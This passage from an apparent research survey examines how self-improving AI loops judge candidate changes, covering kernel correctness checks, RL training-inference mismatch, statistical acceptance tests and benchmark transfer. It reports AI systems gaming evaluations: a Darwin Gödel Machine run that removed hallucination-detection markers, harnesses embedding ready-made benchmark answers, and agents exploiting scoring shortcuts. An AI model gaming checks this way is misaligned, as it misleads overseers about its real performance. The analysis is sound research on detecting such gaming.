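Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found that this kind of check can accept an output of all zeros. KernelBench, a standard benchmark for AI-written kernels, includes a problem that applies softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers. Each row of the output adds up to 1, so a typical correct value is about 0.0000025. The tolerance at the precision they used was 0.01, so an output of zeros passes. Four of the 60 problems they examined had the same flaw.

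Two AI-written kernels in their results passed the softmax problem because of it, though neither returned only zeros. One applied softmax to blocks of 1,024 numbers instead of to whole rows, so each row added up to 384. The other wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored as 283 times faster than the baseline. Checking that each row adds up to 1 would have caught both.

Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, compared testing on varied inputs with a conventional test at one input size. The main experiment used 15 correct kernels and 9 with mistakes typical of language models, such as a missing square root. Sarkar ran each kernel on about 60 inputs of varied sizes, using two number formats, and checked the results against a high-precision calculation. This caught all 9 faulty kernels, which the conventional test had passed, and passed all 15 correct ones. One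 faulty softmax kernel failed on 13 of 30 random sizes but on none of 10 regular sizes. Sarkar planted the mistakes deliberately, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real models make them.

In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) took 2,638 AI-written kernels that another system had already accepted and checked each for properties such as working at several sizes and giving the same result on repeated runs. They found that 62.1% had at least one violation, and 39.5% failed regardless of the tolerance chosen. One kernel's recorded speedup of about 4 times came from reusing the same output memory on every call, so a later result could overwrite an earlier one.

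The headline figures depend heavily on one check, which feeds a kernel infinities and "not a number" values (markers of an invalid result) and requires the output to show them wherever the original would. A kernel that drops such a value can hide a failure in training, but some users of these kernels might never encounter one. Without this check, the 39.5% falls to 8.7% and the 62.1% to 42.9%. The remaining failures still make the conventional test seem weak.

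Production code has similar problems. In *RACER*, Vu and Tan (2026) ran a symbolic checker on 2,408 kernels from 41 code repositories. The checker is like Volta but supports more kinds of kernel. They found 82 bugs, 76 of them previously unknown, and developers or independent contributors have confirmed 41 of the new ones. Vu and Tan sorted the bugs by the main reason a test could miss them.

| Why a test could miss the bug | Bugs | Example |
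|---|---|---|
| Only rare values trigger it | 7 | The kernel keeps a number exactly equal to a threshold when it should return zero |
| The result depends on something the tests did not vary | 11 | The kernel adds its result to whatever an earlier program left in memory |
| The kernel writes outside its output | 6 | The kernel writes 4,096 values into space for 64 |
| The error is smaller than the tolerance | 6 | The kernel adds a small constant that it should subtract |
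| Other reasons | 52 | The tests skip the faulty code, or the fault depends on thread timing |

Even testing every possible input could detect at most 47 of the 82 bugs. The checker proved 1,698 kernels equivalent to a reference in at least one configuration, but each proof covers only the sizes and settings checked. It could not run another 499 kernels. Volta, which has a narrower range, detected 9 of the 82 bugs.

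### Gaps in coverage and self-induced shift

Nearly all of these failures are ordinary gaps in test coverage. A number exactly equal to the threshold, or an array of an awkward size, could have turned up whichever kernel was in use. The faults were already present during testing, and a better test could have found them before adoption, as Sarkar's did. In the previous section's terms, the developer measured the tested gain badly, and the shift term did not contribute to the failures.

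A self-improvement loop can make such gaps more harmful even when the situations don't change. If it generates hundreds of kernels and keeps the fastest one that passes, it will tend to choose kernels that skip some of the work, because skipping work saves time. It would easily have chosen the kernel that scored 283 times faster. The problem here is that the loop selects kernels using a bad test, and a better test fixes it.

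Kernels that write outside their output are a less clear case. The extra 4,032 values may land in memory that another program is using, in which case adopting the kernel changes the situation that program faces. Testing only the kernel's declared output will not reveal this. But the kernel was never semantics-preserving for an observer who can see all of the memory, and Vu and Tan's checker detects such writes before deployment.

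A speedup can also make a harmless flaw harmful. Suppose a fast attention kernel works correctly up to 8,000 tokens and fails beyond that, and that users rarely send longer texts because the old kernel was slow. They adopt the new kernel and begin sending texts of 50,000 tokens, which the old kernel handled correctly, though slowly. This is a true ranking reversal on correctness, caused by the speedup because it led users to send longer texts. It could not have happened if the two kernels had given the same output at every length.

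### When a faster engine produces the training data

Small numerical differences have done the most damage in reinforcement learning, where a language model learns from its own attempts. The model writes answers to a set of problems, a checker scores them, and the training software updates the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then writes the next batch of answers.

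Developers usually run the two halves of this loop on different software. An inference engine is built to generate text quickly, and a training engine calculates how to change the weights. Generation is the obvious part to speed up. *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement in which generation took about 80% of each training cycle.

The two engines load the same weights but carry out the arithmetic in different orders, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. Call the training engine's probabilities $\pi$ and the inference engine's $\mu$. The usual calculation assumes that the answers $y$ came from $\pi$, but they came from $\mu$. With $R(y)$ for the score of an answer, the direction in which the software changes the weights is therefore

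$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big] \quad\text{instead of}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big].$$

Researchers call such data off-policy because it comes from a different policy than the one being updated, although in this case the two policies were supposed to be the same model.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the training and inference engines give most tokens almost the same probability, but for a few tokens the probabilities differ by a factor of nearly 2.7. In one example, the inference engine continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training engine gave the highest probability to a colon and a new line.

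To test whether these differences matter, the researchers built an inference engine, VeXact, whose probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems twice, once with VeXact and once with vLLM, a widely used fast engine. The vLLM run improved at first, but after step 280 its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its score on a separate set of competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and a competition score of 0.534. Because the mismatch was the only difference between the runs, this is strong evidence that rounding alone can cause a collapse, at least on mathematical tasks.

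Part of the reason is that each update improves the model as the training engine computes it, and the improvement may not carry over to the engine that generates the answers. In a check on a smaller model, updates in the first ten steps moved 17.3% of the token probabilities in the wrong direction, compared with none under VeXact. Without VeXact, the next batch of answers comes from the slightly damaged model, and the process repeats.

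The mismatch can also grow during training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found this in *Beyond Precision*, where their runs collapsed at about step 300. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the error in the update is at most a constant times $T^2$, where $T$ is the length of the answer. Around step 100, their models' answers grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000, which raises that limit by a factor of 9 to 16. Training itself had therefore made it possible for the same rounding to do more harm.

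This is self-induced shift, because the model learns from data the faster engine supplies. A quick comparison of the two engines' answers would probably have shown no difference in quality, and a trial stopped before step 280 would have ended before the fall. Common monitoring can also fail to detect this kind of fall. In another VeXact experiment, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps while standard measures of how far the model had moved stayed close to those of the healthy run.

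The harm here is the kind described in the previous section where a change makes conditions worse for both versions, not a ranking reversal between the engines. If the developers switched to VeXact after the collapse, it would run the same damaged weights and probably do about as badly. When whole training processes are compared, the one with the exact engine clearly does better.

The most direct of several remedies is to make the engines produce matching results, as VeXact does. This loses some of the speed, because the fastest way to arrange a calculation varies with batch size.

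Another remedy is importance sampling, which multiplies each token's effect on the update by $\pi/\mu$, so that tokens the inference engine produces too often count for less. The exact ratio removes the bias from each token's probability, but a few very large ratios can dominate an update, so most methods cap it. Qiu and colleagues used a cap of 2 when they generated text in a low-precision 8-bit format. Their 8-billion-parameter model lost accuracy noticeably without the correction but closely matched ordinary training with it. The full set of 8-bit methods raised generation throughput by up to 44%.

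Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, tighten the cap for tokens the model is more confident about. Their method had the best average of those they compared on three mixture-of-experts models. Such models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and mismatch is worse in them because a tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different sub-network.

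Results differ somewhat on how well these corrections last. In the *Beyond Precision* experiments, most forms of importance sampling only delayed the collapse, though one prevented it. Lowering the learning rate once answers began to lengthen kept training stable. In the VeXact experiments, a careful combination of corrections could closely follow the exact engine, but developers may need an exact engine to tune the corrections.

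This episode modestly supports the argument that self-induced shift slows self-improvement. Developers have to check a speedup of this kind over hundreds of training steps, and the larger VeXact comparison used 64 high-end GPUs, whereas Volta's proofs take minutes. But the corrections preserve much of the speed, so the shift makes these speedups harder to adopt without ruling them out.

### Faster and cheaper systems get different work

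Even an exact speedup changes what a system does in the world when timing matters. A collision alarm that gives the same warnings half a second earlier lets drivers avoid crashes that the slower alarm would have warned them about too late. An agent with a ten-minute limit may now finish tasks that it used to abandon. Speed can occasionally hurt, for example when an agent sends requests so quickly that a website blocks it. This harm is unusually easy to fix once someone notices it, because with the right delays the faster system can do whatever the slower one did.

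Lower cost has a broader effect, since people run a cheap system more often and on less important work. Anthropic reports that its staff use Claude for work that would not have happened otherwise. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. GitHub received about one billion code changes in 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026. Anthropic describes this growth as a strain on shared infrastructure and says human code review has become a bottleneck in its own work. Coding agents also became much more capable over the same period, so lower cost explains only part of these changes.

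More use can make average results look worse even when nothing has gone wrong. In an invented example, a company runs an agent 100 times a day. Each run costs \$2 and produces work worth \$5, for a daily profit of \$300. An exact speedup cuts the cost to 50 cents, and the company adds 300 runs a day on minor jobs worth \$1 each. The average value of a run falls from \$5 to \$2, but the daily profit rises to \$600.

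Now suppose every run also takes \$1.50 of a reviewer's time, which the people launching the runs do not pay for. With that time included, the daily benefit was \$150 before the speedup and is zero after it. The faster agent is still better than the slower one at any given number of runs, so the ranking does not reverse, but the company would have been better off without the speedup. It could keep the faster agent and solve the problem by charging for review or limiting the number of runs.

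A speedup can also lead people to give a model inputs on which nobody has tested either version. Vu and Tan credit FlashAttention, a family of fast attention kernels, with making it practical for models to read long texts. A team that had tested its model on ten-page reports might start giving it 500-page ones. An exact speedup cannot make the summaries of those reports any worse, but nobody would have relied on them when the model was slow. Because both versions give the same answers, the team can check the summaries before adopting the fast version by trying the slow one on a few long reports, provided it has guessed how people will use the fast one.

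## Higher scores on a fixed benchmark

A higher score on a fixed benchmark is insensitive to self-induced shift because the questions stay the same, whereas an exact speedup is insensitive because the system's answers do. A candidate that beats the incumbent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software, will still beat it on those problems after adoption.

Let $B$ be the benchmark's distribution of tasks. The protected claim is that the candidate $\pi'$ has a higher average score on $B$ than the incumbent $\pi$, or $J(\pi', B) > J(\pi, B)$. The shift term in this comparison is zero.

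The tasks, the scoring rule, the time limit and the candidate must all stay the same. Tasks that send an agent to live websites can change from week to week, so Zhang and colleagues left them out when they tested *Self-Harness*. A benchmark graded by a language model stops being fixed when someone upgrades the grader. This matters most if the system judges its own work.

### Limiting the chance of ever accepting a bad change

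A claim of higher scores on a fixed benchmark can be false even when distribution shift doesn't affect it, because a developer sees only a sample of results. A loop that tests hundreds of candidate modifications will eventually accept a bad one by luck unless its tests get stricter. The Statistical Gödel Machine, which Wu and colleagues designed as a practical substitute for Schmidhuber's proofs, limits the probability that the loop ever accepts a bad modification.

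Number the tests $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, including those that end in rejection. Before test $k$, the system freezes the candidate $c_k$ and sets an error allowance $\alpha_k$. The incumbent at that point is $s_k$. The test must satisfy one condition, given everything that has happened so far:

$$\text{if } J(c_k, B) \le J(s_k, B), \text{ then } \Pr(\text{accept } c_k \mid \text{history}) \le \alpha_k.$$

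If the allowances add up to at most $\delta$, then

$$\Pr(\text{the system ever accepts a non-improvement}) \le \sum_k \alpha_k \le \delta.$$

This holds because the chance of a wrong acceptance at test $k$ is at most $\alpha_k$, and the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is at most the sum of the chances at each test, even in an endless series. One suitable schedule is $\alpha_k = \delta/[k(k+1)]$. Because $\frac{1}{k(k+1)} = \frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}$, neighbouring terms cancel and the total is $\delta$. With $\delta$ at 5%, the limit is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth.

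A test that meets the condition can work like a bet. The system starts with a stake of 1 and runs both versions on freshly drawn tasks. Let $X_i$, a number between −1 and 1, be the candidate's score minus the incumbent's on task $i$. After each task the system multiplies the stake by $1 + \lambda X_i$, where $\lambda$ is a fraction chosen in advance. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the stake does not grow on average, so its chance of ever reaching $1/\alpha_k$ is at most $\alpha_k$. For the first candidate, this threshold is 40. The system can check the stake after every task and stop as soon as it reaches the threshold.

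In a self-improvement loop, the proposer keeps changing as it learns from earlier tests. The theorem still holds because the system freezes each candidate before drawing the tasks used to test it. This condition applies whatever the history was, even if the proposer has improved, got worse or started looking for bad candidates that will pass. The tests also don't need to be independent, because the sum rule holds however the events are related.

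The theorem requires $B$ to stay fixed. Wu and colleagues "fix an evaluation distribution P" and warn that "Distribution changes require a new valid sampling argument." They also assume that no candidate can rewrite the evaluator, access the test data or alter the record of allowances already used. Sengupta's later design reuses their error budget, but Sengupta does not prove that the design is safe under self-induced shift.

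The theorem does not promise progress, since a system that rejects everything also satisfies it. The amount of evidence it demands can be a serious obstacle. The simplest version of the test runs both systems on $n$ tasks and accepts the candidate only if its average lead exceeds

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha_k)}{n}}.$$

With 200 tasks and an allowance of 2.5%, the candidate needs a lead of 19 points. By Wu and colleagues' formula, about 8,100 tasks are enough for an 80% chance of accepting a candidate that is truly 5 points better, rising to about 13,100 at the tenth test. Better tests need fewer tasks, but Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89.

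Wu and colleagues demonstrated the method on an image classifier, for which data are plentiful. The first candidate gained 11.7 points on the development images and 11.9 on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool, so the system adopted it. The next candidate, derived from the adopted model, gained 0.43 points on the development images. On the separate pool, it got 401 images right that the incumbent got wrong, but got 405 wrong that the incumbent got right, so the system kept the incumbent.

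### Noise, reused tests and gaming

That second candidate's lead of 0.43 points is a small case of selection noise. The system had picked the best of three training runs on the development images, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If 20 candidates are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the top scorer will on average appear 5.6 points better than it is. Testing the winner on new tasks removes this bias.

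Reusing test data leads to the overfitting described earlier, but whether that matters depends on the claim. A harness that an agent has tuned to 64 particular tasks may really be better at those 64, even if its lead disappears on others. Similarly, Wu and colleagues note that new random draws from their image pool support claims about that pool, even when an image comes up twice, but not about images outside it.

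Gaming means raising the score without doing the work the score was supposed to measure. The score really is higher, so more data will not help. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) describes harnesses that had come to contain ready-made solutions to benchmark problems and, in the most extreme cases, no longer called the language model. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping grading scripts and logs in read-only storage that the agent cannot reach. This prevents tampering, but a harness containing ready-made answers would still pass.

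All three problems can arise in a system that nobody ever puts into use, which is how to tell them apart from self-induced shift.

In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) measured how much harm noise and reuse do. They ran a harness-editing loop with two models on three benchmarks, which cover multi-document question answering, reading comprehension with arithmetic, and programming. They repeated each 30-round run with five random seeds. The loop could use 200 examples to judge its candidates, and the researchers held out another 300 for testing. They compared a greedy rule, which accepts any candidate with a higher validation score, with several statistical rules, including two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) and their own method, TRUST.

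TRUST limits the expected share of accepted updates that are seriously worse, rather than the chance of accepting even one. Each acceptance increases the allowance for later tests. A language model reads the candidate and the history and decides how much of the allowance to use, and the guarantee holds even if it chooses badly. TRUST also handicaps the candidate on tasks that the loop may have used before. The guarantee assumes that this handicap is large enough to offset the bias from reuse, but the researchers cannot calculate the exact size needed from data.

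The averages over the six combinations of model and benchmark were as follows.

| Acceptance rule | Accepted updates that were not improvements | Final gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.59% | 23.6 points |
| PACE, which limits errors one round at a time | 1.1% | 22.4 points |
| SGM, Bernstein test | none accepted | 0 |
| SGM, Hoeffding test | 0% | 2.8 points |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 24.8 points |

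Nearly half of the updates the greedy rule accepted were not improvements, yet it finished only about 1 point behind TRUST on average and beat it in two of the six settings. The good updates were large enough to outweigh the bad ones. The strictest rules did much worse because they accepted only three updates across all runs. In this experiment, noise slowed the loop much less than excessive caution did. The greedy rule was still less stable than TRUST. On average, its score fell by 5.0 points at some stage of a run, compared with 0.05 for TRUST.

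A rule that tolerates small losses can let them add up. The formal guarantee for TRUST, as Gao and colleagues set it up, counts an update as an error only if it loses at least 10 points, so several updates that each lose a little could all pass. Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this danger in 2021 under the name "bio-creep", in work on medical prediction software that Wu and colleagues cite as an important forerunner of their own. If a developer only has to show that each new version is "not meaningfully worse" than the last, and every version loses 1 point, the software will be 10 points worse than the original after ten updates, even if nothing about the patients changes.

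Comparing each candidate with a fixed early version as well as with the incumbent would expose the decline. Requiring a strict improvement every time, as the Statistical Gödel Machine does, would also expose it, but would take the additional evidence described above. Bio-creep did not appear in the TRUST experiments, where the largest average fall in any setting was 0.27 points.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

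*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) lets a coding agent rewrite its own harness and uses benchmark scores to guide the search. The first agent has a fixed language model and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few children. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes one new feature and adds it to its own code. The resulting child attempts 10 tasks, then 50 more if it shows that it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, it attempts another 140 if it is among the best agents so far.

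The archive keeps every child that can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. So the system has no acceptance test in the usual sense, and the score only affects how often an agent produces children.

After 80 iterations, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes included editing a specific piece of text instead of replacing the whole file, and making several attempts at a task before choosing the best one. When the researchers didn't update the agent that writes the modifications, the gains levelled off early, which is evidence that some of the improvement was recursive.

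Gains on one benchmark transferred to the other, but unevenly. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a gain of 14.7 points without training on it, compared with 16.5 from evolving on Polyglot directly. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 30 from direct evolution. The SWE-bench agent's harness also worked with other models, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5% and o3-mini from 23.0% to 33.0%.

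The researchers also tried using the system to reduce hallucination, in which a model reports things that did not happen, such as tests it never ran. One version raised its score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect hallucination. The coding gains are more trustworthy because they partly carried over to a benchmark that was not used in the search.

### Whether benchmark gains carry over

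A fixed benchmark adds one more step between the test and the real result. The earlier split of the real change into a tested gain and a shift term therefore needs a third part, with $D(\pi)$ and $D(\pi')$ again standing for the situations that each version meets in use:

$$\underbrace{J(\pi',B) - J(\pi,B)}_{\text{benchmark gain}} + \underbrace{\big[J(\pi',D(\pi)) - J(\pi,D(\pi))\big] - \big[J(\pi',B) - J(\pi,B)\big]}_{\text{carry-over gap}} + \underbrace{J(\pi',D(\pi')) - J(\pi',D(\pi))}_{\text{shift term}}.$$

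The carry-over gap is the candidate's lead over the incumbent on the work the incumbent does now, minus its lead on the benchmark. This gap can be large and negative even before adopting the candidate has changed anything.

The most favorable results come from tests on other tasks in the same benchmark. In *Self-Harness*, the average gain across nine combinations of model and benchmark was 17.9 points on the held-in tasks, which supplied evidence for the edits, and 16.6 on the held-out tasks. For MiniMax M2.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the gain was larger on the held-out tasks (21.4 points) than on the held-in tasks (7.0). The held-out gains are probably somewhat too high, because the rule for accepting edits also used the held-out results.

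*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) used a cleaner split of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing a harness and 34 held out from both. The average pass rate on the held-out tasks was 63.2% for both the initial harness and the evolved one.

Even a clean split can miss a shortcut that relies on a regularity in how the benchmark presents all its tasks. *Bad Genius* (2026) distinguishes this kind of shortcut, which keeps working on held-out tasks, from one that recognises a particular task and fails on them. Catching the first kind requires changing the presentation as well as the tasks. *Harness-Delta Attribution* separates real improvement from overfitting and from gains due to calling the model more often. On average, it attributes 89% of the gain from evolving harnesses to overfitting. If that figure is typical, a loop that appears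 to gain 10 points has really improved by about 1.

In *ModularRSI*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by evolving the harness on tasks from outside the benchmarks. They built 2,000 new tasks, some for general terminal work and some for software repair, and used 120 of each kind. The method edits five parts of the harness separately and then combines them.

| Tasks used for evolution | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
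|---|---|---|
| None (initial harness) | 47.57% | 73.40% |
| Terminal tasks | 52.43% | 75.80% |
| Software repair tasks | 49.44% | 76.40% |

Both harnesses improved on both benchmarks, although the one evolved on software repair kept less than half of the possible gain on Terminal-Bench. The rise from 47.57% to 49.44% is only five more successes in 267 attempts, three at each of 89 tasks. The harness evolved on terminal tasks also helped two other models, by 2.3 and 3.4 points. When the loop could rewrite the whole harness at once, with the same overall budget, the Terminal-Bench score fell to 46.44%, slightly below its starting point.

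In *TransHarness*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a clearer case of a gain turning into a loss. They evolved harnesses on 100 tasks from one software benchmark and tested them on another, DeepSWE, which shares no software projects with the first. Meta-Harness, a well-known method, gained 2.0 points on the first benchmark and lost 4.1 on DeepSWE. If DeepSWE stands in for the real work, the carry-over gap was −6.1 points, with no self-induced shift.

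Xia and colleagues explain the difference between methods by counting the failures a new harness fixes and the successes it breaks. The figures below are shares of all runs on DeepSWE, and small differences are due to rounding.

| Method | Failures fixed | Successes broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 12.7% | 16.8% | −4.1 points |
| Self-Harness | 13.3% | 13.0% | +0.3 points |
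| TransHarness | 13.0% | 9.7% | +3.2 points |

The three methods fix about the same number of failures, and TransHarness does best because it causes fewer failures on tasks that previously succeeded. It adds guidance only when particular signs of trouble appear, and the agent is guided to check the current task's requirements instead of applying a prescribed correction. When the researchers replaced these checks with prescribed corrections, the score dropped to 65.5%, below the original harness's 73.2%.

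The same count shows why gains get harder to carry over as agents get better. Let $p$ be the initial success rate, $r$ the share of failures that the new harness fixes and $q$ the share of successes that it breaks. The net change is

$$(1-p)\,r - p\,q,$$

which is positive only if $q < \frac{1-p}{p}\,r$. An agent that starts at 20%, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, can afford to break successes at up to four times the rate at which it fixes failures. At 90%, it can afford only a ninth of that rate. Many of the largest gains in this literature came from deliberately simple starting harnesses, so they probably overstate what a loop could add to a mature product.

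TransHarness improved strong agents, raising scores by 1.1 to 7.9 points in all 12 combinations of model, harness and benchmark that the researchers tried. The two best results are individually uncertain, with gains of 3.2 points (95% interval −2.4 to 8.8) and 5.6 points (−1.1 to 12.4). The consistent gains across all 12 combinations are better evidence of improvement than either result alone.

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) reports that in earlier work, gains often shrink on new tasks and sometimes vanish, so it mixes tasks from five benchmarks in every batch. Together, these studies suggest that real improvement is possible but usually much smaller than the improvement on the tasks the loop searched over. The result also depends heavily on how the loop makes its edits.

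### A research result that lost its advantage in production

The same difficulty affects AI systems that do research on training methods, where the potential gains are larger. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the open AI safety problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The strong model had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The score was 0 if it did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

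Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but a second method worked on mathematics and failed on coding.

The researchers then tried one of the ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic says the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The failure is less damning than it sounds, because the idea they tried had scored 0.78, not 0.97. It relied on the strong model already having clear preferences between replies, and the model's preferences on the production data were too weak to be useful. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited these preferences badly, since they had tried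 only the simplest way of asking.

The 0.97 may be a little too high. The agents could submit unlimited predictions and received a score each time, which could lead them to overfit to the test. They also looked for shortcuts. On the mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they could score well without using the weak teacher. Limiting submissions did not stop this until the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

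This episode did not involve self-induced shift. The production data differed from the research data before anyone adopted the new method, and a trial on production data revealed the problem. Such trials take time and money, so poor transfer can slow self-improvement, but any laboratory faces this kind of delay when it scales up an idea.

### Better scores and better descendants

For a self-improvement loop, the benchmark score has to predict how well the candidate will perform in use or how good it will be at making further improvements. The Statistical Gödel Machine's guarantee covers only gains on the benchmark $B$, so it can certify a hundred successive gains while the system performs no better in use.

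Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the Darwin Gödel Machine assumes an agent with better coding scores will also be better at modifying itself. But the two abilities may be only weakly related. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system for evolving coding agents, distinguishes an agent's own benchmark score from how well its descendants eventually do. Suppose agent A scores 50% and none of its descendants gets beyond 52%, while agent B scores 45% and has a descendant that reaches 60%. An acceptance test based on the agents' own scores would keep A, even though B leads to a better agent.

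In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, the new agents at iterations 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, but both were ancestors of the final best agent. A strict acceptance test would have rejected them. The archive kept them available, and the version of the system without an archive did worse.

Choosing agents by their descendants is possible but slower. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes a method by Lai and colleagues that pools the results of all of each agent's descendants to decide which agent to modify next. A new agent has no descendants yet, so the loop has to run more rounds on that agent to get any direct evidence.

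Self-induced shift also occurs here. The code that a self-improving agent has to edit changes from one round to the next because earlier versions of the agent wrote much of it, even though the bugs in SWE-bench stay the same. An agent might add a feature that raises its score but makes its own code harder to modify. In the version without an archive, Zhang and colleagues found that one poor self-modification made later improvements harder. Such damage would not show in the benchmark score until the next few agents had tried to build on that code.

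## New tools and permissions

Most of the harness edits described so far changed how an agent used a command line it already had. A new tool or permission can give the agent a new affordance, meaning an action it can take. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, give the example of a model that can't add two six-digit numbers. If it can browse the web, it can get the answer from an online calculator without any change to its weights.

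*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) separates affordances from permissions. An agent connected to a social media site may have permission to read posts but not to publish them, while another agent may have permission to publish but no connection. An agent can publish only when it has both, so granting whichever one is missing lets it take a new action.

Writing a new tool does not always give an agent a new action. Ren and colleagues distinguish between choosing better among existing tools, refining a tool, and creating one. The first two usually help an agent use its existing actions better, and so does a new tool that only combines steps the agent could already take.

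A new action can do harm even though the agent can always ignore it. Adding an action cannot make the best possible agent do worse, provided the world reacts only to what agents do. But a loop adopts a particular candidate, which may use the new action badly. The world can also react to what an agent could do: an agent that holds a company's credit card is a better target for fraud even if it never buys anything. The loop therefore needs evidence about how this candidate will use the action and what will happen when it does.

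### No records of an action the incumbent never took

A developer may want to estimate a candidate's performance from the incumbent's logs without running the candidate, especially if a bad result would be expensive. The usual method is importance weighting, which also corrects for mismatched engines in reinforcement learning. Let $\pi(a|s)$ be the probability that the incumbent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\pi'(a|s)$ the probability that the candidate would. From a log of $n$ decisions with scores $r_i$, the estimate of the candidate's average score is

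$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi'(a_i|s_i)}{\pi(a_i|s_i)}\, r_i .$$

The fraction is each decision's weight. The method gives the right answer on average because the incumbent takes $a$ with probability $\pi(a|s)$, which cancels the denominator and leaves $\pi'(a|s)$. The cancellation works only if $\pi(a|s) > 0$ wherever $\pi'(a|s) > 0$. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, call this condition full support.

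Suppose the candidate would take a certain action in 20% of its decisions, and the action would succeed half the times it was taken. The action would then contribute 10 points to the candidate's score out of 100. A developer tries to estimate that contribution from 10,000 of the incumbent's decisions.

| How often the incumbent took the action | Weight | Expected examples in the log | Standard error |
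|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 2,000 | 0.3 points |
| 2% | 10 | 200 | 1.0 points |
| 0.2% | 100 | 20 | 3.2 points |
| 0.02% | 1,000 | 2 | 10 points |
| Never | undefined | 0 | no estimate |

In the 0.02% row, the error is as large as the contribution, and each success in the log adds 10 points to the estimate. A log 100 times as long would reduce the error to 1 point. If the incumbent never took the action, the weight is $0.2/0$, which is undefined, and a longer log doesn't help.

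The software usually gives no warning of this. It averages over a log in which the new action never appears, which amounts to assuming that the action scores zero. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the estimate is off by the missing actions' whole contribution. If the score is a pass rate, the estimate will be too low for a useful tool, but if mistakes get negative scores, it can hide harm. In one of their examples, scores run from −1 to 0, a good policy averages −0.1 and a bad one averages −0.7. If the bad policy spends 60% of its decisions on actions missing from the log, and each scores −1, the estimate leaves out −0.6 and gives −0.1, the same as the good policy's average, however much data there is.

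Sachdeva and colleagues consider three remedies: forbidding actions missing from the data, extrapolating their value from similar actions, and limiting how often the new policy can take them. Forbidding them defeats the purpose when the modification is the new tool. Extrapolation is only as good as the similarity between actions, and sending an email isn't much like editing a file. The researchers found that limiting use worked particularly well. If the candidate uses the new action in 5% of its decisions, and each decision is scored separately from 0 to 1, the missing evidence leaves at most 0.05 of uncertainty about its average score. The guarantee is weaker for long tasks, where one new action can change everything that follows.

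Logs can have the same gap even without a new tool. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) deals with systems that always make the same choice in the same situation, so their logs contain no evidence about the alternatives. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) presents a method that can fill some of these gaps by using similar situations in which the incumbent chose differently. But if an agent has never had network access, its logs contain no similar situation in which it used the network. A developer can make the incumbent try a neglected action only if the incumbent already has access to it.

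Many self-improvement loops avoid the problem of missing records by running the candidate on every test task, as *Self-Harness* does. The developer then sees what happens when the candidate uses the new tool. For the test to reflect real use, the tool needs to have the same effects in both, which is much easier to arrange for some tools than for others.

### Agents that write their own tools

One way to grade a tool is by the states it makes reachable, meaning the conditions of files, computers, accounts and people that the agent could bring about by some sequence of actions. Let $R(A)$ be the set of states that an agent can reach with affordances $A$. A tool $t$ is only a shorthand for existing actions if

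$$R(A \cup \{t\}) = R(A).$$

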